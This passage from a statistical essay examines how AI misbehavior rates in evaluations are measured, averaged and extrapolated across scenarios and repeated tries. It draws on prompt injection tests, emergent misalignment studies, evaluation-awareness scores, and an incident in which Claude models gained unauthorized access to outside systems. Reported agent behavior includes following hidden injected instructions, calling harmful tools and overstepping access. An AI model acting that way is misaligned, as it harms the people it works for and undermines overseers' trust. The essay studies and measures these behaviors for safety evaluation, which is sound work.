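A run ends as soon as the agent calls the harmful tool, so it counts as misbehavior if the agent gives in at any stage. The score therefore resembles an any-of-k rate, although the tries are not independent and the pressure grows from one to the next. As a rough illustration, if an agent had the same chance of giving in after each of the twelve messages, in every scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79% would correspond to about 12% per message, and o3's 10.5% to about 0.9%. A test with three messages would have given both models much lower scores.

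The denominator contains only situations in which the safe route is broken. An agent can avoid a bad verdict only by persisting with a tool that never works or by giving up. The 79% measures how often the agent yielded under those conditions, which are unlike most office work. The score also depends heavily on the harmful tool's name. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

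Sehwag and colleagues use "scenario" for both the 979 stories and the 5,874 versions of them, so the number of scenarios in the test is ambiguous. Under the definition used here, each version is a separate scenario because the model reads different messages. But six versions of one story are likely to produce related results, so they carry less information than six unrelated stories. The leaderboard's margins don't seem to allow for this. Qwen3-8B's score is 75.2% with a margin of 0.1 points, while even 5,874 unrelated scenarios, run once each, would leave a standard error of about 0.6 points. A margin of 0.1 points can describe how closely repeated runs of the same test agree, but it is too small to describe how much the score would change with a new set of scenarios.

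### Anthropic's automated behavioral audit

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the automated behavioral audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios. The audit of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions, or two sessions per description, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method. A judge model scores each session on roughly 30 dimensions of behavior, so a single audit produces many numerators.

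Two samples per scenario would be just enough to show whether the within-scenario rates vary, but the audit's sessions only loosely correspond to samples of a scenario. An investigator model writes the tested model's instructions, plays the user, and can rewind or restart the conversation when a line of questioning is unproductive. Two sessions from the same description can therefore involve quite different situations, and one session can contain many tries.

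Some of the audit's results are shares of transcripts above a cutoff, much like Bloom's elicitation rate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one from the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The model scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that signals inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Because the 43% is a share of transcripts, it doesn't show whether the same scenarios reveal the test every time. As cheema points out, it also doesn't show in which direction the awareness changed the behavior.

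Other results are overall comparisons. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as a "slight regression" on overall misaligned behavior in the audit. Such a change could come from a few scenarios getting much worse or many getting a little worse, and a developer would respond to those two cases very differently.

### Breadth against depth under a fixed budget

If testers draw n scenarios at random and run each m times, the variance of the estimated average rate (the square of its standard error) is:

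```
variance = S/n + W/(n × m)
```

S is the variance of the within-scenario rates p_i across scenarios. W is the average of p_i(1-p_i), which measures how unpredictable single runs are within a scenario. The total number of runs is n × m, so if that total is fixed, the second term stays the same however the testers divide the runs. The first term shrinks only when n grows, so one run per scenario is best for estimating the average.

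In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 91% of runs on a tenth of the scenarios and in 1% of runs on the rest, for an average of 10%. The testers can do at most 1,000 runs.

| Scenarios × runs | Standard error of the average | Standard error for a single 91% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.9 points | 29 points |
| 500 × 2 | 1.3 points | 20 points |
| 100 × 10 | 2.7 points | 9 points |
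| 10 × 100 | 8.5 points | 3 points |
| 1 × 1,000 | 27 points | 0.9 points |

The first row resembles Bloom's design, and the last is the agentic misalignment design with more runs. With ten scenarios, the testers also have a 35% chance of drawing no bad ones. They would then report a rate of about 1% with a misleadingly small spread.

The 1,000 × 1 design cannot distinguish this model from one with a 10% rate in every scenario. Running 500 scenarios twice each can, because both runs would be bad in about 41 scenarios for the uneven model and about five for the even one. But two runs per scenario can't show how the rates are distributed across scenarios or reliably identify the worst scenarios. With ten runs in each of 100 scenarios, the uneven model would behave badly in almost every run of about ten scenarios, and the pattern would be obvious.

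Scenarios also cost more than runs when people have to write or check them. Scale AI used 54 reviewers with advanced degrees to check PropensityBench. If a new scenario costs r times as much as a run, the average is most precise with about √(r × W/S) runs per scenario. In the example, W is 0.0171 and S is 0.0729, so even if a scenario costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number is only about five. Running each scenario a hundred times to estimate an average would make sense only if scenarios were extremely expensive or differed very little from one another.

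Testers who want both the average and the worst scenarios can work in two stages. In the example, they could run 500 scenarios once, which estimates the average to within about 1.3 points, and then spend the other 500 runs on the 50 or so scenarios where the model misbehaved, giving each ten more runs. The model would misbehave nearly every time in about 45 of these and almost never in the other five or so, where the first bad run was luck. The testers have to keep the two sets of runs separate. Adding the second set to the average would inflate it, and adding the first run to a flagged scenario's own rate would inflate that too, because the testers chose the scenario for that bad run.

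## What can an average over scenarios hide?

An average can hide where the misbehavior occurs. To see this in real data, you need both the per-sample rate and the scenario share from the same runs, and few publications give both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report released with the model in July, does.

The figures come from tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read while working for someone else. The agent misbehaves if it follows the hidden instructions. In the coding and computer-use tests (computer use means operating a computer through its screen), the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic reports the percentage of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios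 with at least one success.

### One scenario out of fourteen

The computer-use test makes 2,800 attempts on each model across 14 scenarios. Opus 5 followed the hidden instructions in 15 of them (0.54%) when it had no extra safeguards and could reason in writing before acting (a setting called thinking). All 15 were in the same scenario, so the rate was about 7.5% in that scenario, or 14 times the average, and zero in the other 13.

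If every scenario had a rate of 0.54%, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1-(1-0.0054)^200, or about 66%. We would then expect about 9 of the 14 scenarios to have at least one success, and all 15 successes would almost never fall in the same scenario.

So no scenario in the test had a rate of 0.54%. People whose work resembles the bad scenario face a much higher risk, and everyone else's risk is close to zero, at least from this attacker. The average also depends heavily on which scenarios the test includes. It would have been zero without the bad one, and 1% with a second one just like it.

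Shade can change the planted text between attempts, so the 200 attempts at a scenario are not exact repeats. The 7.5% is itself an average over the texts Shade tried in that scenario, and a few effective texts could account for most of the successes.

### Similar averages, different spreads

The table gives some of the July results with thinking on and no extra safeguards. The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's figures.

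| Test and model | Per-sample rate | Scenarios affected | Even-spread prediction | Average rate in affected scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 | 7.5% |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 | 1.7% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 | 14% |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 | 12% |
| Browser use, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 | 43% |
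| Browser use, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 126 | 50% |
| Browser use, Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 12 | 13% |

Opus 5 has almost the same per-sample failure rate in coding as in computer use, but the failures are distributed differently. In computer use they are concentrated in one scenario, which an engineer could study in detail. The coding failures are spread over a third of the scenarios, with an average rate under 2% in those, and would be harder to trace to a cause.

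The browser test uses attacks written by professional red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it), with ten attempts per scenario. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts overall, but 48 scenarios had no successes, and in the other 81 the attacks worked about half the time. If the model had been equally vulnerable in every scenario, only about three would have had no successes.

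Sonnet 5's browser failures are spread much more evenly, with no obvious weak spot to fix. Twelve attacks succeeded across nine scenarios, so at least six of the nine had only one success in ten attempts.

Values in the "scenarios affected" column can be compared only within a test, because the number of attempts per scenario differs between tests. Even within a test, one of the two measures can rise while the other falls, which a later section covers.

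Most published averages come without a scenario share. In another test in the same system card, Opus 5 received 61 malicious coding requests ten times each and refused 89% of the time. It could have always accepted six or seven of the requests and refused the rest, or it could have had a one-in-nine chance of accepting any of them. In a test on election integrity, with 12 scenarios and ten conversations for each, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of conversations. It could have failed almost every time in one scenario or about once in each of the 12.

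The same problem affects an earlier chart from Anthropic, which shows a 1.4% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in browser use with improved safeguards. Each bar in the chart represents roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% is between 30 and 45 successes. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment, so all of these successes could have come from one environment.

### The same tests two months later

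Anthropic repeated the tests in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the computer-use results showed the same pattern. With thinking on, Opus 5 followed the hidden instructions in 0.18% of attempts, and all five of those attempts were again in one scenario.

The September card also corrects an error in July's coding and computer-use tests, where the newest models had used thinking in runs labeled "without thinking". July's second computer-use rate for Opus 5, 0.39%, therefore came from nearly a repeat of the first test, and it too came from a single scenario. With thinking actually off, the September rate was 3.57%, spread over 4 of the 14 scenarios.

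Anthropic had changed the set of browser-use scenarios, which now numbered 110. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.09% of attempts, and 7 scenarios had at least one success. If attacks had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, the expected number would have been about 21.

In coding, by contrast, Opus 5's rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of affected scenarios rose from 13 to 27 of 40. This is probably because a different model answered many of the requests. In September, a filter for cyberattack content could pass requests to the older Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of those sent to Opus 5. Combining the two models' July rates in those proportions gives about 4.3%, more than enough to explain the rise.

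For Fable 5.1 the effect was even larger. Its coding rate was 9.26%, but Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to it. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is a reasonable measure of the product as tested, since users get the same substitution, but it is almost useless as a measure of Fable 5.1's own behavior.

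Anthropic also reports results from a stronger version of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with thinking, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in every scenario, including the 13 where the older version had never succeeded. How concentrated the successes are therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and a scenario with no successes may still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has tried.

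### Emergent misalignment, question by question

Misbehavior can also be concentrated in some scenarios without an attacker. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on examples of insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*.

The measured rate of misbehavior depended on which questions were counted. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the original team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. The eight questions are enough to show that the effect exists, which was the original study's main point, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

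Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a broader test with 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as deception and power seeking, and had each model complete every sentence three times. They also repeated the GPT-4o experiment and compared the results on six tests. How much training on insecure code raised misalignment depended on the prompts. The increase was 13.4 percentage points on their own test, 19.5 on TruthfulQA, an established test of truthfulness, and 23.1 on a test of deception.

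Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme version of the problem in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. They then asked it the eight questions from the original study, 100 times each, and got no misaligned answers. When they reworded the questions to mention the sea or fish, some misaligned answers appeared. The rate was 8.7% for a message from someone bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% for a question about making quick money in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about guests at a seafood dinner party.

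In a second experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers asked the same questions but added an instruction to answer inside a code-like template resembling the training data, the rate rose to 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, it rose from at most 2.1% to 43.3%.

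A test that mixes prompts with and without the template could report almost any rate between those extremes. If 1% of the prompts had the template, the GPT-4o model would score between 0.25% and 0.65%, and most readers would call it safe. If half had it, the same model would score about 12.5%.

An average can also hide an opposite trend in a single scenario. With the template, the overall rate of misaligned answers rose steadily as Dubiński and colleagues increased the share of insecure code. But on a question offering the model one wish, GPT-4o's rate fell over part of that range. To check this, they trained six models at each of three key mixtures, and the drop was too large to be noise.

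### How to find concentration

The simplest tool is a histogram of the within-scenario rates. For Opus 5's computer-use test in July, it would show 13 scenarios at zero and one at 7.5%. With few samples per scenario, chance alone also spreads out the rates, so it helps to compare the histogram with the one expected if every scenario had the same underlying rate.

Another useful number is the share of all misbehavior that comes from the worst scenario. In the Opus 5 example it is 100%, while equal rates would make it one fourteenth, or 7%. The measure works less well in tests with many scenarios and few samples in each. In the browser test, each scenario could account for at most 10 of the 406 successful attacks on Opus 4.8, so the worst scenario's share could not exceed 2.5% however uneven the rates were. Testers can then count the fewest scenarios that together account for half of the misbehavior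 instead.

Both tools require counts for each scenario, and the two published figures cannot be used in their place. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 200 times across 7 scenarios. The worst scenario could have had anywhere from 29 to 194 of those successes, so its attack success rate was between 14.5% and 97%.

The third tool is the between-scenario variance S from the previous section:

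```
S = average of p_i^2 - (average of p_i)^2
```

S is zero when all scenarios have the same rate. Computing S from the observed rates c_i/m_i overstates it, because chance makes the observed rates more spread out than the true ones. The correction is to estimate each p_i^2 as c_i(c_i-1)/(m_i(m_i-1)), the fraction of pairs of samples in which both are bad. The square of the overall average needs a similar but usually much smaller correction.

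S is easier to interpret as a fraction of its largest possible value, p(1-p), where p is the average rate. The fraction is 1 for the invented model A and 0 for model B, if B's true rate is 10% everywhere. For Opus 5 in computer use, it is about 7%, even though one scenario accounts for every failure. Opus 5 resisted most attacks in that scenario too, so knowing the scenario still doesn't let you predict the result of a single attempt. A report can mislead if it gives only this fraction or only the worst scenario's share of failures, because the share measures where the failures are and the fraction measures how predictable they are.

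Another way to measure this is the chance that, given one successful attack, another attempt at the same scenario also succeeds. If successes were spread evenly across scenarios, this chance would be about equal to the overall success rate. For Opus 5, all 15 successes were in one scenario, which was attempted 200 times. Leaving out any one of those successes, 14 of the other 199 attempts succeeded, or 7%, compared with 0.54% across the whole test. For Opus 4.8 in the browser test, the chance given one success is at least 45%, compared with 31.5% overall.

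### The case for the average

The average has one property that no other measure in this section has: it predicts totals. If scenario i makes up a fraction w_i of real use, the expected number of bad runs in N runs is:

```
expected bad runs = N × (w_1 × p_1 + w_2 × p_2 + ...)
```

The expression in parentheses is a weighted average of the within-scenario rates. For a given average, the expected total is the same however the successes are spread across scenarios. If the 14 computer-use scenarios were equally common in real attacks, a million attempts against Opus 5 would produce about 5,400 successes, whether they all came from one scenario or equally from all of them. A company budgeting for incidents that each cost about the same needs the average, and the scenario share wouldn't help.

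The average is at its best when the runs are a sample of real use, because the weights are then correct automatically. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That implies fewer than 100 in a million completions, for this mix of work. (The monitored traffic includes some test runs, so the weights are not purely those of everyday use.)

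An average also takes fewer runs to estimate than the details of the distribution, as the previous section showed.

### Who chooses the weights?

Most tests are not samples of real use, which weakens this argument. Researchers choose the scenarios, and a plain average gives each one the same weight, however often people will encounter it. If the bad computer-use scenario made up one in a thousand real attacks instead of one in 14, and the other scenarios still had no successes, a million attempts would produce about 75 successes. If it made up half of them, there would be 37,500. Anthropic's data are consistent with all of these totals.

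The tests are reasonably designed, but they don't aim to be realistic. Anthropic picked the browser scenarios so that the model always sees the attack, and it let Shade train on the same coding scenarios that Shade would later attack. Anthropic calls this a "deliberately permissive threat model", because real attackers seldom know the target so well or get so many attempts. Such a test is good for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but its average doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

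Adding scenarios can change the average substantially, as happened in another prompt injection test, which Gray Swan built with several government institutes and AI developers. In July, the test had 28 scenarios, and an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In September, it had 37 scenarios, and the chance was 4.8%. The nine added scenarios became usable because Anthropic had stopped reporting results for some older models that had been targets in the contests that supplied the attacks. If Opus 5's rate on the original 28 stayed at 2.0%, and each scenario counts equally, the nine new ones must average about 13.5%.

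The set of attacks also grew, and requests could now pass to an older model, so the new scenarios may not explain the whole increase. But Anthropic found that passing requests to an older model did not make its Fable models any easier to attack in this test. Much of the rise in Opus 5's published rate probably comes from a decision about which other models to list.

The average also depends on the mix of scenario types. In the same test, Fable 5.1's chance of failure within 15 attempts was 1.0% overall, but 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. For someone who uses the model only to operate a computer, the relevant figure is 4.1%.

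Real incidents raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic found the first three in a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, a rate of one in 47,000. After finding a fourth elsewhere, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which put the rate at about one in 120 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 because the second search covered more kinds of transcripts.

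All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The most useful rate would be the rate among runs with that error, since it would indicate what to expect the next time someone makes a similar mistake. Adding hundreds of millions of unrelated transcripts to the denominator doesn't help estimate that rate.

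Even when the scenarios are a fair sample of a wider population, an average that depends on one of them is very uncertain. If Opus 5's 14 computer-use scenarios were a random draw, the standard error of the 0.54% rate would be about 0.54 points, as large as the rate. Treating the 2,800 attempts as independent would wrongly give a standard error of 0.14 points.

Reporting the lowest and highest within-scenario rates partly solves this problem, because any weighted average of the scenarios must fall between them. For Opus 5 in computer use, that range is 0% to about 7.5%. The highest rate still depends on which scenarios the testers included, and with few samples it tends to be partly due to luck. A better solution is to publish the number of samples and the number of bad ones for every scenario, so that readers who know their own mix of uses can calculate the average that applies to them.

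## How fast does the chance of at least one occurrence grow with the number of tries?

An average rate gives the expected number of bad runs. The chance of at least one bad run is the relevant figure when someone retries an attack until it works, or when a company runs the same job every night. For a single scenario with a within-scenario rate of p, the chance of at least one bad run in k independent tries is 1-(1-p)^k.

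If the chance of an occurrence on each try, p, is 1%, the chance of at least one occurrence is 9.6% after ten tries, 63% after 100 and 99% after 459. At first this chance grows almost in proportion to the number of tries, k, because a small number of tries rarely includes two occurrences. The growth slows as k approaches 1/p, where the chance is about 63% for any small p. The chance of no occurrences, (1-p)^k, falls exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with each extra try.

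### Why uneven rates slow the growth

Suppose a test has two scenarios, each with a rate of 1%. The any-of-100 rate is then 63% for each. If the rates are instead 0% and 2%, their average is still 1%, but the any-of-100 rates are 0% and 87%, which average 43%. The average falls because the any-of-100 rate drops by 63 percentage points in the first scenario and rises by only 23 in the second, where most sets of 100 tries already contained a bad one at the 1% rate.

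The same thing happens with any mixture of rates. Let m be the mean of the within-scenario rates, and take k to be at least two. The second derivative of (1-p)^k with respect to p is k(k-1)(1-p)^(k-2), which is never negative, so the curve bends upward and never drops below any of its tangent lines. For the tangent at p = m, this means:

```
(1-p_i)^k  ≥  (1-m)^k - k(1-m)^(k-1) × (p_i - m)
```

When we average both sides over the scenarios, the last term disappears because the differences p_i - m average zero. The average of (1-p_i)^k, which is the chance of no occurrence, is therefore at least (1-m)^k, the chance an even spread would give. So the any-of-k rate cannot exceed the even-spread prediction, and it equals the prediction only if all the rates are the same. This is a case of *Jensen's inequality*, by which the average of an upward-bending function is at least the function of the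 average.

At two tries, the shortfall is exactly S, the between-scenario variance from the previous section. At larger k, it also depends on the rest of the distribution. More tries never reduce the chance of at least one occurrence, so the any-of-k rate is at least m. The invented model A, which always misbehaves in one scenario and never in the others, has an any-of-k rate of exactly m. A per-sample rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any-of-100 rates from 1% to 63%.

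### A worked distribution of rates

To calculate the curve, you have to assume a distribution of rates across scenarios. The usual choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a,b), which has mean a/(a+b). Its density at a rate p is p^(a-1) × (1-p)^(b-1) / B(a,b), where B(a,b) is the constant that makes the total probability one. When a is below one and b is above one, many scenarios have rates close to zero and a few have much higher rates.

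The chance of no occurrence is the average of (1-p)^k over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1-p)^k only raises the power of (1-p), so the result has the same form with b+k in place of b, and the integral is:

```
chance of no occurrence in k tries = B(a, b+k) / B(a, b)
```

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that, for large k, the chance of no occurrence in k tries falls roughly as a constant times k^(-a). Under this *power law*, multiplying the number of tries by ten always cuts that chance by the same factor.

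For example, if rates across scenarios follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, the mean rate is 1%, but about half of the scenarios have rates below one in 10,000 and about 2% have rates above 10%.

| Tries per scenario | Any-of-k rate, Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Even-spread prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 21.7% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 37.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 50.2% | over 99.9% |

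The uneven model needs about 220,000 tries to reach the 63% chance that the even model reaches in 100. This is because the easy scenarios produce their first bad sample early, and most of the scenarios still clean after many tries have very low rates. If the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the chance that the next try is bad after j clean ones is a/(a+b+j). Here that chance starts at 1% and falls to 0.09% after 100 clean tries.

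The share of scenarios with at least one occurrence keeps rising slowly as the number of tries grows. With each tenfold increase in tries, the misbehavior appears in about a fifth of the scenarios that had not yet shown it. If 22% of scenarios show it within 100 tries, many of the other 78% will show it with more tries.

### Scenarios that can never fail

A beta distribution has no scenarios with a rate of exactly zero, so its any-of-k rate eventually approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues point out that some requests may be unbreakable for a given attack, for example because a filter blocks them every time. If a fraction z of scenarios has a rate of zero, the any-of-k rate levels off at 1-z:

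```
any-of-k rate = (1-z) × (any-of-k rate among the other scenarios)
```

In the two-scenario example with rates of 0% and 2%, the chance of at least one occurrence is 43% after 100 tries, close to its ceiling of 50%. On a chart, a curve approaching a ceiling can look much like a slow power law. Telling them apart requires measuring the chance at several widely spaced values of k, and even then a per-try rate of zero is hard to distinguish from one in a million.

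### Published rates at several attempt counts

Prompt injection tests are among the few that report success at more than one value of k. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the best-known example, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules in 44 scenarios, and the organizers kept 4,700 of the attacks that worked. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rate for that model as 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

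If the misbehavior were spread evenly across scenarios, the chance of at least one occurrence would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The model's chance is only slightly lower than this at ten attempts, but at a hundred it is far lower, at 63%. Using the single-scenario formula to calculate a per-attempt rate from that 63% would give 1.0%, when the true rate is almost five times as high.

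The beta model doesn't fit these three figures well either, since the beta distribution that matches the first two predicts 85% at a hundred attempts. A cruder model, in which 63% of the scenarios have a rate of about 7.5% and the rest have a rate of zero, fits much better. It gives 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%. Three figures can't establish that this is the true pattern, but they suggest that the chance of at least one occurrence has a ceiling.

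The ceiling may come from the test rather than the model. The 4,700 attacks average about 107 per scenario, so if each attempt uses a different one, a hundred attempts use up nearly all the attacks for that scenario. If none of them works, the scenario's measured success rate stays at zero, even if new attacks would succeed.

Anthropic stopped reporting this benchmark in 2026 because its models were scoring too close to the maximum to tell apart. It replaced the benchmark with the Gray Swan test from the previous section, which uses at most 15 attempts. The table shows results from both benchmarks and from tests with the adaptive attacker Shade, alongside what an even spread would give. The Shade figures for Opus 4.5 come from its system card, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's reporting.

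| Test and model | One attempt | More attempts | Even-spread prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% in 100 | 99% |
| Second benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Second benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Second benchmark, Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |
| Shade, coding, Opus 4.5 with thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% in 200 | 45% |
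| Shade, computer use, Opus 4.5 without thinking | 0.71% | 28.6% in 200 | 76% |
| Shade, computer use, Opus 4.6 with thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99.9% |

Every measured rate is below the even-spread prediction, as expected if scenarios differ and attempts are independent. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is already large at 15 attempts, so its weaknesses are probably concentrated in a minority of scenarios. The predictions for the two Claude models in that benchmark are rough because a rate rounded to 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%.

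The comparison is looser for Shade, because an attacker that learns between attempts could beat the even-spread prediction. Shade still falls far short of that prediction, which suggests that the differences between scenarios outweigh whatever it learns.

### Different attacks or the same one again

In both Gray Swan benchmarks, the attempts are different attacks, not repeats of one prompt. The second benchmark builds on a competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They made a benchmark from the competition by taking up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario. Anthropic's test uses newer scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. "One attempt" therefore means one use of an attack that has already worked somewhere, and an amateur's first try would succeed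 less often.

The chance of at least one success also grows faster when each try uses a freshly chosen attack than when every try repeats the same one, provided some attacks work more often than others. Say a scenario has 100 possible attacks, of which ten always work and 90 never do. An attacker who picks one at random has a 10% chance of success on the first try. Over ten tries, the chance of at least one success rises to 65% if the attacker picks an attack at random for each try, but stays at 10% if they repeat the first one. Jensen's inequality applies a second time here, to the differences between attacks within a scenario.

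Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a formula that covers both cases. An attacker makes N random variations of a request and collects M answers to each:

```
chance of at least one success =
  1 - average over requests of [average over variations of (1-p)^M]^N
```

Here p is the success rate for one variation of one request. With M = 1, every try uses a new variation, so the result depends only on the average of p across the request's variations. With N = 1, the attacker repeats a single variation. A published any-of-100 rate could come from 100 variations tried once each, one variation tried 100 times, or ten variations tried ten times each, and these three rates can differ a lot.

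### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Running every scenario 1,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues developed SABER to predict the any-of-k rate from fewer tries. SABER has to assume a shape for the distribution because it predicts the rate for values of k larger than the number of samples taken, where the unbiased estimator is undefined.

SABER first runs each request n times and counts the successes. It then finds the beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. This step works with the counts rather than treating the observed rates as exact, which matters because a request with no successes in 100 tries may still have a rate of 0.5%. Finally, the main version of the method extends the measured result with the power law:

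```
clean share at N tries = clean share at n tries × (n/N)^a
```

For example, if 60% of requests are still clean after 100 tries and a is 0.3, then about 30% should be clean after 1,000, for an any-of-1,000 rate of about 70%. Starting from the measured share makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the fitted distribution, because only a has to be right.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. In one combination, the true rate was 88.0%, while SABER predicted 88.9% and the baseline predicted 65.4%. SABER's largest error was about six points.

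Unlike the even-spread prediction, the baseline puts each request's own observed rate into 1-(1-p)^1000 and averages the results. A request with no successes in its first 100 tries gets a rate of zero and counts as safe for any number of tries. As a result, the baseline was not too high in any of the twelve combinations. Much of SABER's advantage comes from avoiding this mistake.

The test was also fairly easy. The true rate at 1,000 tries was above 72% in every combination and above 97% in half of them, which leaves little room for a large error in percentage points. In one case SABER predicted 99.71% and the true rate was 99.97%, an error of only 0.26 points, but the predicted share of clean requests was about ten times too high. Singh and Singh used this harsher scoring when they found the beta model so far off on grade-school math problems. SABER is useful for estimating whether a weak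 model will fail on most requests or only three quarters of them. These results give much less reason to trust it for a model that still resists 98% of attacks after 1,000 tries.

### Why the safest scenarios control the curve

After k tries, the behavior has occurred in nearly all scenarios with rates well above 1/k and in almost none with rates well below 1/k. The share of scenarios where it has not occurred is therefore close to the share with rates below about 1/k. At large k, the growth depends almost entirely on how many scenarios have very low rates, which is what a small test measures worst.

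In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used this fact to explain why researchers had found power laws both in math problems solved by repeated tries and in attacks on models, although each single problem or request should follow an exponential. Each of the 128 math problems and 159 harmful requests they checked did follow an exponential. They then proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b-1).

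Their result also explains why the small open model Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an attack success rate that rose faster than any power law. Attackers succeeded on every request within the number of tries allowed, so there were no nearly unbreakable requests to slow the rise in the average.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) treats the two kinds of growth as cases of one formula. If some scenarios have rates arbitrarily close to zero, the share of scenarios still clean after k tries falls as a power of k. If even the safest scenario has a rate q above zero, the clean share eventually falls as that power multiplied by (1-q)^k, which shrinks exponentially. With q = 0.1%, this extra factor has little effect at 100 tries, but it reduces the clean share to about a third of what the power law alone would give at 1,000 tries, and to almost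 nothing at 10,000.

In their experiments, the slow regime appeared with a weak attack or none. A strong attack on Llama 3.2 3B produced the fast regime, but the more robust GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law even under attack. They interpret this to mean that a strong enough attack on a weak enough model leaves no request entirely safe.

Biroli disputes both regimes. In his model, the within-scenario rates are *log-normal*, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Extremely low rates are then rarer than under any power law, and the exponent keeps growing with the logarithm of k. In attacks on a small open model, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at a few hundred. Ten times as many tries reduce the clean share by a fifth at an exponent of 0.1 and by 99% at an exponent of 2.

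| Work | Assumption about the lowest within-scenario rates | Clean share at large k |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, main model | Beta distribution, density near zero proportional to p^(a-1) | Falls as k^(-a) |
| Feng and colleagues, extension | A fraction z at exactly zero | Levels off at z |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Any distribution with density near zero proportional to p^(b-1) | Falls as k^(-b) |
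| Halder and colleagues, fast regime | A minimum q above zero | Falls as a power of k times (1-q)^k |
| Biroli | Log-normal | Falls faster than any fixed power of k |

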